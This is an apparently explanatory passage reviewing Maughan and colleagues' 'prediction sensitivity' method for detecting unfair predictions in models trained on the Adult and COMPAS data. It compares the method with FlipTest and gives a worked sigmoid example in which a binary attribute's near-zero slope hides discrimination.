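Maughan and colleagues tested the method by comparing an ordinary model with one intended to be fair. They treated people who got different predictions from the two models as likely cases of unfairness. For the Adult and COMPAS data, they trained the second model on the original records plus copies with the protected attribute flipped. They then measured how often a likely case had a higher sensitivity than another person; chance would give 50 per cent. For fully trained models on the original test records, the figures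 were about 70 per cent for sex and 67 per cent for race on Adult, and 76 and 75 per cent on COMPAS. The figures varied considerably between training runs, especially on Adult.

A model trained on flipped copies can still discriminate through proxies, so the standard for this test is uncertain. Maughan and colleagues acknowledge that some apparent false alarms may be real detections of discrimination.

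They defend the simple flipped copies against FlipTest, whose generator produces more realistic records. They accept that the generator may capture correlations better, but warn that it may not produce the "out-of-distribution counterfactuals" that would expose a model's failures. This is a reasonable concern, but they didn't run FlipTest on the same models, so they don't show how often it misses such failures or how many of the failures would affect real people.

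Prediction sensitivity can miss failures too. Maughan and colleagues say it won't if the second network captures the relevant correlations and the slopes describe the columns' influence well. The second condition can fail for a column with only two values. Suppose a model's output is 1/(1 + e^(10 − 20m)), where m is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman. Men get almost exactly 1 and women almost exactly 0, but the curve's slope at both ends is only about 0.0009. Prediction sensitivity would be close to zero for everyone, while a flip test would change every result, even if some of the flipped records were unrealistic, such as women listed as husbands.
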